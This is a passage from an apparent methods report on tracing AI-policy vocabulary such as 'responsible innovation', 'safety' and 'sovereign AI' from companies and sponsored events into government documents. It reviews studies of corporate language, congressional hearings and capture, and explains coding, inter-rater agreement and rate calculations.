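| 2007 | "responsible research and innovation" | Workshop on nanotechnology in the Netherlands | de Saille |
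| 2008 | "responsible innovation" | Dutch research council's funding programme | Owen and colleagues |
| May 2011 | "responsible research and innovation" | Commission workshop in Brussels | de Saille |

The Brussels workshop is the most important entry for anyone studying events. The Commission's research department invited academics, funders and consultants for two days, and few if any of them had heard the phrase before, according to Owen and colleagues. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible Research and Innovation*, recorded at the time that a Commission director, Octavi Quintana, opened the meeting with the words "We need your help to define responsible research and innovation". So the guests gave meaning to a phrase that officials had supplied. Someone who found the phrase in the guests' papers in 2012, and then in the Commission's plans, could easily have concluded that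 the academics had lobbied for it.

These accounts come from people close to the policy, including René von Schomberg, who worked on it at the Commission. De Saille offers a useful check because she worked from 123 documents, mostly written or funded by the Commission. The 13 that discussed the phrase all dated from 2011 or later. She also found a practical motive. The unit responsible for science and society faced being broken up, and the euro crisis meant that every programme was judged on economic growth, so a phrase that joined "responsible" to "innovation" suited the unit well.

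The workshop's papers show that the phrase's meaning shifted within two days. Participants drew a mind-map of what the phrase might cover, then voted. De Saille reports that "thinking for the whole of mankind 200 years ahead" lost out to "market-uptake and technological progress". The category with the most votes was "embedding innovation in society", but the map has only the word "embedded", which seems to refer to embedding the new framework in European research policy.

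A week later, at a workshop in London, von Schomberg circulated the definition that most later writers quote. It describes a transparent process in which "societal actors and innovators become mutually responsive to each other" about whether an innovation and its "marketable products" are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. In *A vision of responsible innovation*, von Schomberg (2013) still noted that there was no agreed definition.

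The Commission clearly adopted the phrase, making it a theme of Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014. The case that the phrase affected policy is much weaker. Randles and colleagues report that the budget for science-and-society work rose from €330 million to €462 million under the new label, but it had already risen from €88 million to €330 million under the old ones. The Commission's options for responsible research ranged up to a binding legal measure, but it chose the one called "improved business as usual".

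The Commission then changed what the phrase meant. By 2014 it was defining responsible research by six "keys": public engagement, gender, ethics, science education, open access and governance. Owen and colleagues give a bureaucratic explanation, that the keys were headings from an existing work programme and keeping them gave the programme and its staff continuity. The Commission later dropped governance because it seemed too hard to implement. The phrase itself faded under the next programme, Horizon Europe, and Randles and colleagues describe its "rapid rise and sharp demise" in European policy.

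### What two studies of the phrase found

In March 2016, Genus and Iskandarova searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for titles containing "responsible innovation". After removing duplicates, they had 269 publications, more than 90% of them published since 2011. Only about 23% reported original data. A title search misses papers that use the phrase only in their text, so 269 is a minimum, but the increase after 2011 is far too large to be a result of the search method.

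They then read a section of a 2012 chapter by von Schomberg closely, using discourse analysis, the systematic study of how language defines problems, assigns roles and makes some positions seem natural. They noticed that his definition puts "innovators" next to "societal actors", as though innovators stood outside society. He calls new technology an "advance", which assumes the answer to a question the public is supposed to debate. He writes "we" and "our" where readers might disagree. They object more broadly that this literature portrays the public as waiting to be invited to take part. This kind of reading depends on the reader's judgement, and one chapter can't represent a whole field, but almost everyone in the field cites this one.

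Randles and colleagues compared two collections of documents. The first held academic articles about responsibility in science, whatever phrase they used. These articles fell into seven clusters, mostly about fraud, research ethics and the training of scientists, and seldom cited articles in other clusters. The second held documents, including policy reports, that used "responsible research and innovation", and 27 of these discussed the idea in depth. Half of the people who wrote those 27 had worked on projects funded by the European Commission, and a third had roles in national or European science policy. Only one person, Richard Owen, was prominent in both collections.

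A small group therefore produced much of the early writing about the phrase, and the Commission, which was promoting it, paid many of them. If a chip maker had done the same, critics would call it academic capture. Although the Commission had no product to sell, it had a programme to defend, so researchers should be as suspicious of public sponsors as of private ones.

### What companies kept and what they dropped

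The scholarly definition that spread furthest outside Brussels came from Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). They developed it partly alongside a British project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. It has four parts. Anticipation means asking early what might follow from an innovation. Reflection means that researchers examine their own assumptions and commitments. Public involvement brings other people into the discussion of what the work is for, and responsiveness is the capacity to change direction because of what they say. Britain's engineering research council adopted the framework as policy a year later, a rare case in which both the source and the date of uptake are clear.

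*Tech Giants' Responsible Innovation and Technology Strategy* (Li, Yigitcanlar and colleagues, 2023) is the best survey of company usage. It covers the 100 largest technology companies by market value and identifies 26 with public guidance on responsible technology, mostly about AI. Not all 26 used the phrase "responsible innovation", because the search also accepted words like "ethical", "trust" and "transparent". Microsoft writes of "Responsible AI" and Amazon of the "Responsible Use of Machine Learning". Both phrases replace "innovation" with another noun, so "responsible" describes a product or the customer's use of it, whereas the scholars used it for a way of deciding what to make.

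Li and colleagues did not code the guidance for the four parts of the scholarly definition, but their quotations allow a partial comparison. Anticipation is the best preserved of the four. Adobe promises special care over bias where a product could affect someone's job, housing, credit or health. Several companies promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can check or override the system but has no say in whether the company should build it. Sony says it will respect the diversity and human rights of its customers and other stakeholders, which is a promise about how it will treat them. Promises to change or abandon a product because the public objects are the hardest to find, though none of the study's five headings covers them directly. Affordability, which affects who benefits, was mentioned twice across all the documents, and security 33 times.

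It is not clear that companies got this language from the EU. Li and colleagues state that the discussion originated in Horizon 2020, but that programme started eleven years after Hellström's paper. Companies also had an older source of their own in "corporate social responsibility", which, as Randles and colleagues point out, goes back to the 1950s. An executive who had spent years approving corporate responsibility reports could have put "responsible" in front of "AI" without any European influence.

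"Responsible innovation" can also be the name of a department. Meta had a Responsible Innovation team of engineers and ethicists who looked for possible harms in its products, but disbanded it in September 2022. In American lobbying, both sides use the words. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand called their 2022 cryptocurrency bill, which the industry broadly welcomed, the Responsible Financial Innovation Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, campaigns for safeguards on AI and often opposes the large AI companies. A congressional aide who uses the phrase after a sponsored dinner could have got it from any of them. Because few people would argue for irresponsible innovation, as Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe remarked in 2012, the phrase is very easy to pick up and its source is very hard to trace.

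### "Safety first" before AI

"Safety first" spread through American industry in the early 1910s as a slogan for preventing accidents at work, partly through industry events. In 1912 an association of electrical engineers in the iron and steel industry convened a safety congress in Milwaukee that led to the founding of the National Safety Council. The phrase later took on a political meaning in Britain, where Stanley Baldwin's Conservatives lost the 1929 general election under the slogan "Safety First", by which they meant steady government.

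No AI company can therefore have introduced officials to the phrase. In writing about AI, it is mostly an adjective, often used by journalists. The press regularly calls Anthropic "safety-first", while the company describes itself as an AI safety and research company. An official who promises a "safety-first approach" to AI may be echoing a company, a newspaper or a workplace safety slogan.

It is more useful to ask which kind of safety the speaker means. Product safety concerns harm to the people who use or meet a product. Nvidia meant this kind when it launched a safety system for self-driving cars at its own conference in March 2025. Catastrophic risk concerns harm on a very large scale, such as an AI system helping somebody make a biological weapon or escaping human control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe dangers, addresses this kind of safety.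 Companies also use "safety" to mean protecting their reputation. For example, a chatbot's refusal to tell a crude joke protects its maker more than its user. Advertisers use the term "brand safety" for keeping their advertisements away from offensive material.

The three senses are easy to confuse because a speaker can move between them in a few sentences and because their remedies overlap. For example, testing a model before release could serve all three. One way to tell them apart is to ask who gets hurt if the precaution fails, and then what the speaker wants done. People worried about product safety tend to ask for recalls, liability or age limits, while those worried about catastrophe tend to ask for limits on who may build or obtain the most powerful systems. If a speaker proposes only more communication, the concern is most likely reputation.

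Officials' speeches need the same treatment. The British government used "safety" in the name of its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to refer mainly to catastrophic risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and used "safety" to mean excessive caution. A program that only counted words would wrongly record him as having adopted the language of AI safety.

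### OpenAI's language, 2015 to 2025

Wilfley and colleagues provide the best numbers on how one company's use of these words changed. They collected 424 articles published between December 2015 and July 2025 in the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, and studied its research publications. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" were treated as one, and counted each concept by year. They then used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the documents that used "ethics" or a related word.

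Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, mentioned ethics, and 11 of those used the word once. One of the articles that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included "Ethics". OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three papers that used it most were written with outside partners, so the audience and the co-authors seem to have made a difference.

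Mentions of safety on OpenAI's website rose from 64 in 2022 to 384 in 2023 and 687 in 2024. These are counts, not rates, and part of the increase is surely just more text, since OpenAI became a much bigger company with more to announce after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. But more text cannot explain why mentions of "governance" fell from 33 to 18 between 2023 and 2024 while mentions of safety nearly doubled. OpenAI's emphasis did move towards safety, but the study can't measure by how much without dividing the counts by the number of words published.

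The phrases containing "safety" also changed. In 2016 to 2018 they included "concrete safety problem". Mentions of the word jumped to 121 in 2019, partly because of Safety Gym, a software tool for researchers. "Safety bounty" and "safety incident" followed, then "safety risk" and the name of a safety and security committee, and by 2025 "safety testing" and "safety check". Over the decade, the phrases shifted from describing a research problem to naming procedures. Procedures are easier for a regulator to copy, so a researcher looking for OpenAI's influence on an official text would do better to search for phrases like "safety testing" than for "safety" alone.

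Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that the result is significant ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation. Their numbers don't support the first claim very well. The count for ethics was zero in each of the first four years and peaked at seven in 2024, so there was hardly any ethical vocabulary for safety to replace. The charge of ethics-washing also fits poorly, because the company so rarely mentions ethics. They do show that safety became the heading under which the website discusses security, governance and openness, so a reader could conclude that questions about jobs or fairness were someone else's responsibility.

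### Did industry take these words over?

Critics of the industry often argue that companies took public-spirited words and emptied them of meaning. Others argue that companies accepted standards the public can now hold them to. If the second view is right, the words should come with promises specific enough that outsiders can tell when a company breaks them.

There is little evidence that the word "responsible" changed much of what companies made. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) examined more than six million papers published from 2010 to 2022, and found that 34.5% of companies that publish AI research had published any on its ethical and social side. These companies' patents seldom cite such research, though this is weaker evidence because a company can learn from a paper without citing it in a patent. Google's 2018 AI principles listed weapons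 among the uses of AI that it would not pursue. In February 2025 it removed the list and kept the word "responsible".

The word had no firm public meaning for industry to take over, contrary to the takeover story. In the policy documents that Randles and colleagues studied, responsibility for innovation was collective and forward-looking, and ethical rather than legal. Nobody can sue a company for failing at such a duty. The Commission had also replaced the scholars' four demands with its own programme headings before most of these companies wrote their guidance.

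Companies are easier to hold to "safety" than to "responsible", because some of them attached it to commitments that people can check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promises by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. Google disputed this, and no penalty followed, but the parliamentarians could cite a written commitment more specific than a promise to be responsible. Similarly, the US Federal Trade Commission can act against false claims about what a product does, but vague boasts usually count as ordinary sales talk.

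The takeover charge is therefore fair for "responsible", which the Commission helped take over, but only partly fair for "safety". A sponsor gains very little by getting officials to repeat "responsible innovation", since the phrase commits nobody to anything. It would gain far more if officials accepted the company's own tests as the meaning of "safety".

### When a phrase is too common to trace

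Some phrases have so many possible sources that no search will find the right one. These checks can still rescue part of the question:

- Search for something rarer that travels with the phrase, such as an unusual definition, a list in a particular order or a mistake.
- Look in the official's own earlier papers, such as House travel forms.
- Find out how many comparable offices were using the phrase in the same month. If most were, attendance at one event explains little.
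- Write down which sense the official used, and compare it with the sense used at the event. A mismatch is good evidence against a link.
- If these turn up nothing, record the date by which the phrase was in general use and drop the claim about where the official got it. The claim that the official heard it at the event may still stand.

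## Measuring the language of events, companies and policy documents

Once a researcher knows how old a phrase is and what its users mean by it, they can measure how much each group uses it and when that changed. This mostly takes careful reading. The researcher collects texts by stated rules, writes instructions for labelling them, has two people label every text separately and settles their disagreements. It is safe to compare companies with officials, or one year with the next, only after these steps. Several studies of AI policy have done parts of this, but none of those described here followed the language of a particular sponsored event into an official text.

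### Choosing the texts

To study an event, a researcher needs a corpus with three kinds of text: the event's own recordings, slides and session titles; what the sponsors published elsewhere; and what officials wrote before and after the event, including officials who did not attend. The researcher should set the dates, the kinds of document and the treatment of duplicates before looking at the results, to avoid the temptation to add a speech because it supports a particular conclusion.

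The choice of texts can greatly change what a study finds. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. For the other 75, they searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only articles from Reuters, which an earlier analysis had rated the most reliable of 11,520 news sites, and then only those with certain words in the headline, which left 683. They chose 181 of these by title and sampled 75 across the three periods.

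Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The researchers chose forum articles about regulation and the control of narratives, so the 40% mostly reflects their interests. The Reuters figure is a better guide to ordinary news coverage, but those articles were also filtered by headline, using words such as "antitrust", "regulat" and the names of companies such as Nvidia, Google and Meta. A story about an antitrust case against Google would pass the filter, while one about nurses objecting to AI in hospitals might not. The filter probably accounts for some of the lawbreaking in Birhane and colleagues' findings.

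### Coding every text twice

A codebook lists the labels that coders may use. Each label needs a definition, an example that fits and a near miss that does not. A codebook for "safety" might have separate labels for product safety, catastrophic risk, reputation and unclear passages. It also has to specify how much text each label covers. Birhane and colleagues labelled whole articles, so a story with one sentence about red tape counts the same as a story entirely about red tape. Labelling sentences avoids this but takes much longer. Hiding the author's name from coders is a good idea where possible, since they may read a passage less generously if they know Google wrote it.

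Birhane and colleagues used a codebook of 27 mechanisms of influence in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in companies they regulate), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Coders could also choose "no capture", and they described in their own words any narrative that an article's speakers used to justify industry influence. Two team members read each article separately and copied out the passages that supported their labels.

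The two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles. Their choices partly overlapped for 44 and did not overlap at all for 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve when coders can pick any number of 27 labels, but having no overlap on more than a third of the articles is a poor result. It suggests that capture is difficult to recognise in a news story, even for people who have spent months defining it.

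They then discussed every disagreement. Some were oversights. In two cases about copyright and privacy, both coders had chosen "disregard existing laws", but only one had added "misinterpret laws" because the company also claimed to have acted legally. Another dispute concerned a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and the German defence start-up Helsing, which one coder had labelled as economic pressure on a government. The team decided that this label required an explicit threat and removed it from this case. They also dropped any label that one coder still thought had too little evidence.

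Discussion of this kind improves the labels, but it doesn't show that two new coders using the same codebook would choose the same ones. Having two new coders label 20 of the articles would be a quick test. Many researchers also calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two coders each mark 15 of 100 passages as presenting regulation as an obstacle, and ten of those passages are the same. They agree on 90 passages, the ten that both marked and the 80 that neither did. Two people who each marked 15 passages at random would agree on about 74.5, because most passages would get no mark from either. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance (90 − 74.5 = 15.5) by the most there could have been (100 − 74.5 = 25.5), which gives 0.61. Researchers often look for about 0.8 before they rely on a label.

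Software can label far more documents than people can. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a system for scoring AI policy documents with keywords, topic modelling (which groups words that tend to occur together) and language models. The methods gave similar results for how documents divide their emphasis between competing priorities. This agreement is encouraging, but methods built on the same definitions can make the same mistake. To check for this, researchers usually have people label a random sample without seeing the program's answers, and report how often the two sets of labels differ.

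### Turning counts into rates

Long documents contain more of nearly every word. Suppose a ministry's 2025 AI strategy uses the phrase "AI factory" 12 times. The ministry's officials then attend a sponsored summit, and its 2026 strategy uses the phrase 24 times. These numbers are invented.

| | 2025 strategy | 2026 strategy | 2026 strategy without annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 8,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
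| Uses of "AI factory" | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Uses per 10,000 words | 15 | 8 | 24 |

The new strategy uses the phrase twice as many times as the 2025 strategy, but it is also much longer, so the count alone does not show that the summit worked. The rate fell from 15 to 8 uses per 10,000 words, which could suggest that the ministry lost interest, but it fell only because the new strategy includes 20,000 words of budget annexes that never use the phrase. The 2025 strategy had no annexes, and when they are left out, the rate rose from 15 to 24. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which parts of a document to count, and publish the counts and lengths as well as the rates.

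Rates are also misleading for short documents. A 500-word press release that uses the phrase once has a rate of 20 per 10,000 words, higher than the rate for the whole 2025 strategy. For press releases and speeches, it is often better to report the share that use the phrase at least once.

Even the corrected rise, from 15 to 24, does not show that the summit had an effect. If a ministry that sent nobody went from 14 to 23 over the same year, the phrase was spreading anyway. Testing whether the summit caused the rise requires a proper comparison of people who attended with people who did not.

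*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) shows why length matters in real documents. It compared 2,664 public comments on 40 potential American AI regulations. With comment length held constant, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while government bodies, universities and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone by supplying the facts. The study doesn't show what companies supply at dinners and briefings, where nobody else is submitting evidence.

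### What Birhane and colleagues found

After settling their disagreements, Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles had none, all from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, which appeared in 55 articles, and evasion of the law. Reuters articles from the first two periods had about two mechanisms each, and those from around the Paris summit in early 2025 had about three. The increase may be real, or Reuters may have been reporting on the industry differently by then.

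Speakers in 49 of the 100 articles used at least one narrative to justify industry influence. Birhane and colleagues grouped these narratives into 11 types. The table gives the share of articles containing each of four of the most common types.

| Narrative | All 100 articles | Forum articles (25) | Reuters articles (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 15% | 28% | 11% |
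| Competitiveness | 12% | 24% | 8% |
| Inconsistent rules | 7% | 12% | 5% |

National interest, which includes talk of an "AI race", ranked third, so its share must lie between 12% and 15%. The order of the leading narratives is somewhat uncertain, because "regulation stifles innovation" appeared in ten Reuters articles and red tape in eight, while red tape was ahead in the forum articles. All of the leading narratives were common enough that an official could have met them in an ordinary week's news without going to an event.

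Two of the 27 mechanisms are especially relevant to sponsored events. "Corporate sponsorship of events" covers companies that sponsor an event to promote themselves or to suggest that they support certain principles. "Government adopting industry framing" covers officials who repeat or consider only the industry's positions. These are separate labels, so the study does not link the officials to the events. Birhane and colleagues chart how often each mechanism appears but do not discuss either total in the text. They report that officials' adoption of industry framing appeared alongside the competitiveness narrative in eight articles, so it appeared in at least eight of the 100 articles. It also appeared alongside "regulation stifles innovation" and red tape in five articles each.

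Adoption in this sense is also narrower than uptake, because the definition requires officials to ignore, refuse or diminish other approaches. A minister who heard every side and then borrowed a company's phrase would not qualify. A minister who had believed for 30 years that regulation hurts growth might well qualify, without having learned anything from a company. Press reports are a weak source for the other label because journalists rarely write about who paid for a dinner, so a low count would be poor evidence of how often companies sponsor events.

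Birhane and colleagues say their results do not establish that the mechanisms correlated with or caused what regulators did, and that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That conclusion may be right, but it depends much more on the wider literature they review than on the 249 instances. Their laboratory's funders include the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate. Neither foundation sells AI, but a reader who checks the funding of an industry study should check this study's funding too.

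### When companies and officials share words but disagree

Counting words can't show whether two speakers want the same thing. Evers's *Talking Past Each Other*, presented in 2024, compared how the European Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about "ethical AI" between 2017 and June 2023. The Commission texts included its 2019 ethics guidelines, 2020 white paper and 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The company texts were published principles, policy papers, blogs, videos and submissions to the Commission's public consultations. Evers used critical discourse analysis, which looks at how language supports or hides power, and asked separately whether the three used similar words and whether they meant similar things by them.

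The words matched closely. All three listed safety, privacy, accountability and fairness among their principles. Google had no transparency principle but covered it under accountability, and Microsoft discussed social benefit only in other documents.

The meanings matched less well. For the Commission, transparency included explaining a company's business model and keeping records that would let a specialist trace how a system reached a decision. Microsoft wrote more generally that people should be able to understand how AI systems behave. On fairness, all three concentrated on biased data and technical fixes, but only the Commission mentioned unfair competition and price collusion as sources of harm. The biggest difference was that the Commission saw voluntary principles as a step towards law, while the companies regarded them as enough.

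These differences became clear when the Commission proposed binding law in 2021. The proposal would have given the authorities access to companies' datasets and, in some cases, their source code. Google and Microsoft objected, citing security, data protection and trade secrets. The proposal also required training data to be "free of errors and complete". Google replied that this demanded "a level of perfection that is not technically feasible", and Microsoft argued that the rule would be unworkable in some cases. All three favoured stricter rules for higher risks, but the Commission wanted a single law for all sectors that specified what companies had to do, while the companies preferred separate rules for each sector that set targets and left the methods to them.

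Evers describes the earlier period as largely "hegemonic", a term from the Italian political theorist Antonio Gramsci for a view so dominant that people take it for common sense. The companies may also have had little reason to object to guidelines that nobody would enforce. Evers allows for this, noting that they may have written what they thought would look good. The study covers only two companies, and a single coder chose the passages and identified the themes. Evers does not claim that the proposal alone caused the change.

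The Commission set out its risk-based approach in the 2020 white paper, and the companies endorsed it in their replies. Evers concludes that the Commission may have contributed to their preference for this approach. A researcher who started with the replies could wrongly infer that the Commission had taken its vocabulary from the companies.

Researchers studying sponsored events should compare a company's summit speech with what the company submits when a law is about to bind it. If an official and an executive both praise "transparency" on stage, researchers should check whether they agree about who gets to see the data.

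### Who repeats whom in hearings

Parliamentary hearings are public, bring legislators and executives into the same room, and usually have published transcripts. This makes them a good place to look for uptake, if the researcher notes who spoke first.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then coded passages of one to six lines into themes. Industry witnesses commonly expressed three ideas that senators took up: that AI has enormous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are serving American values.

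The best-fitting example concerns cancer and climate change. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company hoped its tools would one day help with both, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". Altman's qualification had disappeared, a pattern Leach noticed more widely. The order of the remarks is consistent with Blumenthal taking the idea from Altman, but many people had talked about AI curing cancer before 2023, so he may have got it elsewhere.

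In another example, William Dally of Nvidia told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", which Leach pairs with Senator Cory Booker's remark that there was no way to put the genie back. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Dally's testimony was not Booker's source. The remarks show that the two men shared an idea, which is Leach's main interest, but they are not evidence that a senator repeated a witness.

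Some of the readings are also open to dispute. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach takes this as a belief that the technology cannot be stopped, but Blumenthal could just as easily have been predicting what Congress and the companies would do.

The number of industry witnesses also depends on how one counts. Leach counts ten among 16 participants, a clear majority, but 21 people testified, and ten of 21 is slightly less than half. The list of witnesses puts the researcher Yoshua Bengio under both academia and the technology industry, though he had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Leach gives representative quotations rather than totals, so a reader can't tell how often senators challenged the industry's claims. The coding looked for ideas that rest on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest.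 Coding for fear of AI would have found examples too, since Altman told the same subcommittee that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

In *Lobbyist Framing of Artificial Intelligence in Canada*, Ferraiuolo and Ojo (2025) applied critical discourse analysis to federal parliamentary committee hearings. They found that lobbyists used particular language to advance their own interests, but that policymakers gave AI's risks more weight than its benefits. Ferraiuolo and Ojo attribute this emphasis on risk to negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to good. They also found that marginalised groups were poorly represented, and that the committees' recommendations did not properly account for the risks those groups felt.

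These studies appear to disagree about what legislators do after listening to industry. The difference may come from the two countries or the two sets of witnesses. It may also come from the researchers' questions, because a legislator can believe both that AI will cure cancer and that it will ruin elections. To find out, researchers should use a single codebook to record the risks and benefits in every statement by senators in Washington and committee members in Ottawa. The Canadian result is still a useful warning, since those legislators heard a good deal of lobbying and did not simply adopt the lobbyists' emphasis.

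Better data would help show who used a phrase first. *C-QUERI* (2025) is a dataset of questions and answers from American congressional hearings, whose public transcripts rarely come in a form that lets researchers analyse single exchanges. It was built to compare how members of different parties ask questions, but it could also show whether a senator used a phrase in a question or only after a witness used it in an answer.

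Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, worked on a larger scale, using software to compare lobby groups' position papers with speeches by members of the European Parliament. The software looked for passages that were similar in meaning or where one statement followed logically from another. Because no list of true links exists, they checked their results against members' retweets of lobby groups and their published meetings with them. The best version scored 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means roughly that, given one linked pair and one unlinked pair, the software would rank the linked pair higher 77% of the time.

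This is good enough to suggest which members a researcher should look at first. It can't show that a group influenced a member, because a centre-left member and an environmental group will use similar language even if they have never met, and a lobby group may have copied the member.

### How wording changes with the audience

Executives speak differently in different settings. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven AI executives and investors. The "doctrine" is Pérez-Urbina's name for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a utopian future or as proposing a technical or non-technical answer to a concern.

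The scores are adjusted for length and give some labels twice the weight of others. In Pérez-Urbina's illustration, a 2,000-word text has six sentences with a label of weight two and four with a label of weight one. That is three and two per 1,000 words, for a weighted total of 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. Adding 2 for responses to concerns that reinforce the doctrine gives 10. If sentences pointing the other way total 5, the text's adherence score is 10 − 5 = 5. Its balance score is the smaller total divided by the sum of both, 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, where 0.5 would be even. The scores are useful for finding texts to read closely, but the weights are one person's judgement, and different weights could change the ranking.

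Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time. Sundar Pichai of Google wrote a slightly critical newspaper article in 2020, arguing that AI needed regulation, and a strongly enthusiastic blog post about the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025. Altman's score jumped between an opinion piece in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 and an essay on his own website that September. The most critical text is the set of remarks that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prepared for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Thirteen of the 14 texts acknowledged some risk, and all 13 then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that favoured technology.

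Pérez-Urbina warns that changes in an author's score over time may reflect the purpose, audience or venue of a text instead of a change of mind. The selection rules make it hard to tell which. When an author had written several texts, Pérez-Urbina preferred two of different types, such as a blog post and a newspaper article, so the texts being compared often come from different venues.

The two summit texts suggest that the host's theme affects the tone. Amodei sounded cautious for a summit about safety, and Pichai sounded eager writing about a summit devoted to action. Governments hosted both summits, so officials may have had some influence on the companies' language. Two texts are too few to establish this, especially as the political mood changed between them. A better test would compare the same executive in the same month at a trade show, in a hearing, on a podcast and in a filing to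 a regulator. If the wording differs a lot, a collection of company blog posts will not contain what officials heard.

### The texts that are missing

Pérez-Urbina excluded talks and podcasts that had not been published as articles, because speech is long, vague and partly non-verbal. This ruled out Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had written nothing eligible. The choice was reasonable for one person with limited time, but it removed the kinds of language that matter most for studying events. Recorded keynotes and podcasts are public, and software can transcribe them cheaply, though someone has to check who is speaking.

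Closed and paid sessions are much harder to measure. Nobody has published a transcript of the dinners in Austin, and R Street's course for congressional staff is off the record. At the AI+ Expo, partners ran their own sessions. The sessions a sponsor controls most closely are often the ones nobody records, so the gaps are not random. If a phrase began at a private dinner, a researcher working from public texts would credit it to whoever published it first. If that was an official, the company would appear to have copied the government.

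Official texts can also be unavailable. In *La construcción del dilema entre innovación-regulación*, Bouza García (2025) examines the claim that Europe must choose between innovation and regulation. The consultation documents for the EU's code of practice on AI were not available when the article was finished in June 2025, so it uses coded arguments from earlier EU consultations on digital regulation, mostly about the Digital Services Act, and relies on other people's accounts of how the AI code was written. Drafts are even harder to obtain. According to the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Evidence* (2026), Canadian senators met on 4 May 2026 to examine AI's effects on human rights and set aside part of the meeting to consider a draft report in private. The transcript covers the public discussion, but researchers would need the draft to see which phrases the senators added or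 removed.

Language creates another gap. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African governments' AI strategies, had to leave out some material because of translation. It also cautions that official strategies often contain ambitions beyond what a government can soon carry out. A phrase in a strategy is therefore good evidence that a government has taken up the language but poor evidence of any effect on policy, so the corpus should also include budgets, contracts and enforcement decisions.

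A researcher can limit the harm done by missing texts by listing each one and the reason it is missing. Agendas, speakers' slides and attendees' notes can stand in for some of the missing sessions. If a session stays closed, public texts can show at most that an official's language moved towards the sponsor's after the event, not whether anyone used the sponsor's wording in the session.

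## Two framings followed into government: "sovereign AI" and "winning the AI race"

Two framings have left enough public records to be traced from company events into government documents. "Sovereign AI" is the idea that a country should have its own AI systems, trained on its own data and run on computers within its borders. Nvidia promoted the idea to governments that might buy its chips. "Winning the AI race" presents AI as a contest between nations, chiefly the United States and China. The *All-In* podcast co-hosted a summit with that title in Washington in July 2025, where President Trump launched his AI Action Plan.

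The tables below grade each possible link. "Documented" means a recording, an official record or a participant's own statement shows the link. "Likely" means the dates, contacts and wording fit, though another source could explain them. "Unsupported" means the only evidence is resemblance or the order of events, or the dates count against the link.

### "Sovereign AI" before Nvidia

Jang (2025), in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, collected all 485 articles containing "sovereign AI" in the news database Nexis Uni up to 19 April 2025. The earliest appeared on the news site WalesOnline on 22 February 2023, and the phrase then spread to India, South Korea, Germany, Australia, France and other countries. Huang began pitching the idea to governments only in late 2023, according to The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, so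 Nvidia probably did not coin the phrase. Jang does not describe the WalesOnline article, but it may have been a report of a House of Commons committee hearing that day, at which an executive from the telecoms company BT said Britain needed its own large language model.

Jang concludes that Nvidia played a central role in shaping and amplifying the phrase. This is plausible, but it is a judgement from reading the articles, and Jang doesn't report how many of them mention Nvidia. Comparing the monthly number of articles that quote Huang with the number that quote only officials would be a fair test. Searching for the exact phrase also misses related terms such as "AI sovereignty" and "sovereign compute".

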